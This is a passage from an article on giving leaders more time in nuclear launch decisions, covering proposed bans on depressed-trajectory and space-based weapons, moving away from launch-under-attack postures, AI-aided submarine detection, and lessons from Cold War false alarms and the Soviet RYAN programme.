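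Each minute that an agreement added to the shortest missile flight time would give the president another minute to decide. Lin suggests banning submarine missiles on depressed trajectories, which fly lower and arrive sooner, as well as weapons that strike the ground from space. Lin would also ban anti-satellite weapons, which could blind the sensors that detect a launch. One advantage of these limits is that states can observe an adversary's missile tests but not its use of AI. Longer timelines might also reduce the pressure to use AI. Agreement would be politically difficult because the nuclear powers would have to give up weapons or options they value. Kimball reports that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear arms.

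A state can gain far more time by deciding not to launch under attack. Kimball urges the nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. A president who planned to wait for the first explosions would not have to decide before the warheads landed, so a false alarm or fake video could not rush the decision. Cold War false alarms support this approach, since in each case evidence that the alarm was false already existed or arrived within minutes. Opponents answer that the United States would lose its silo missiles, and that an adversary might be more tempted to strike first if it expected no launch before impact. Losing the silo missiles would be more serious if submarines became easier to find. Vaddi doesn't think AI is close to making the oceans transparent, but McGuire is "profoundly worried" that better detection will make submarines vulnerable.

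Extra minutes help much less with decisions that already take days. The Soviet officers who collected signs of a Western attack for the RYAN programme had years to do so, and their reports still increased Moscow's demand for more reports. A leader who is considering first use has time to question a forged report, but needs a reason to doubt it and someone willing to voice that doubt.
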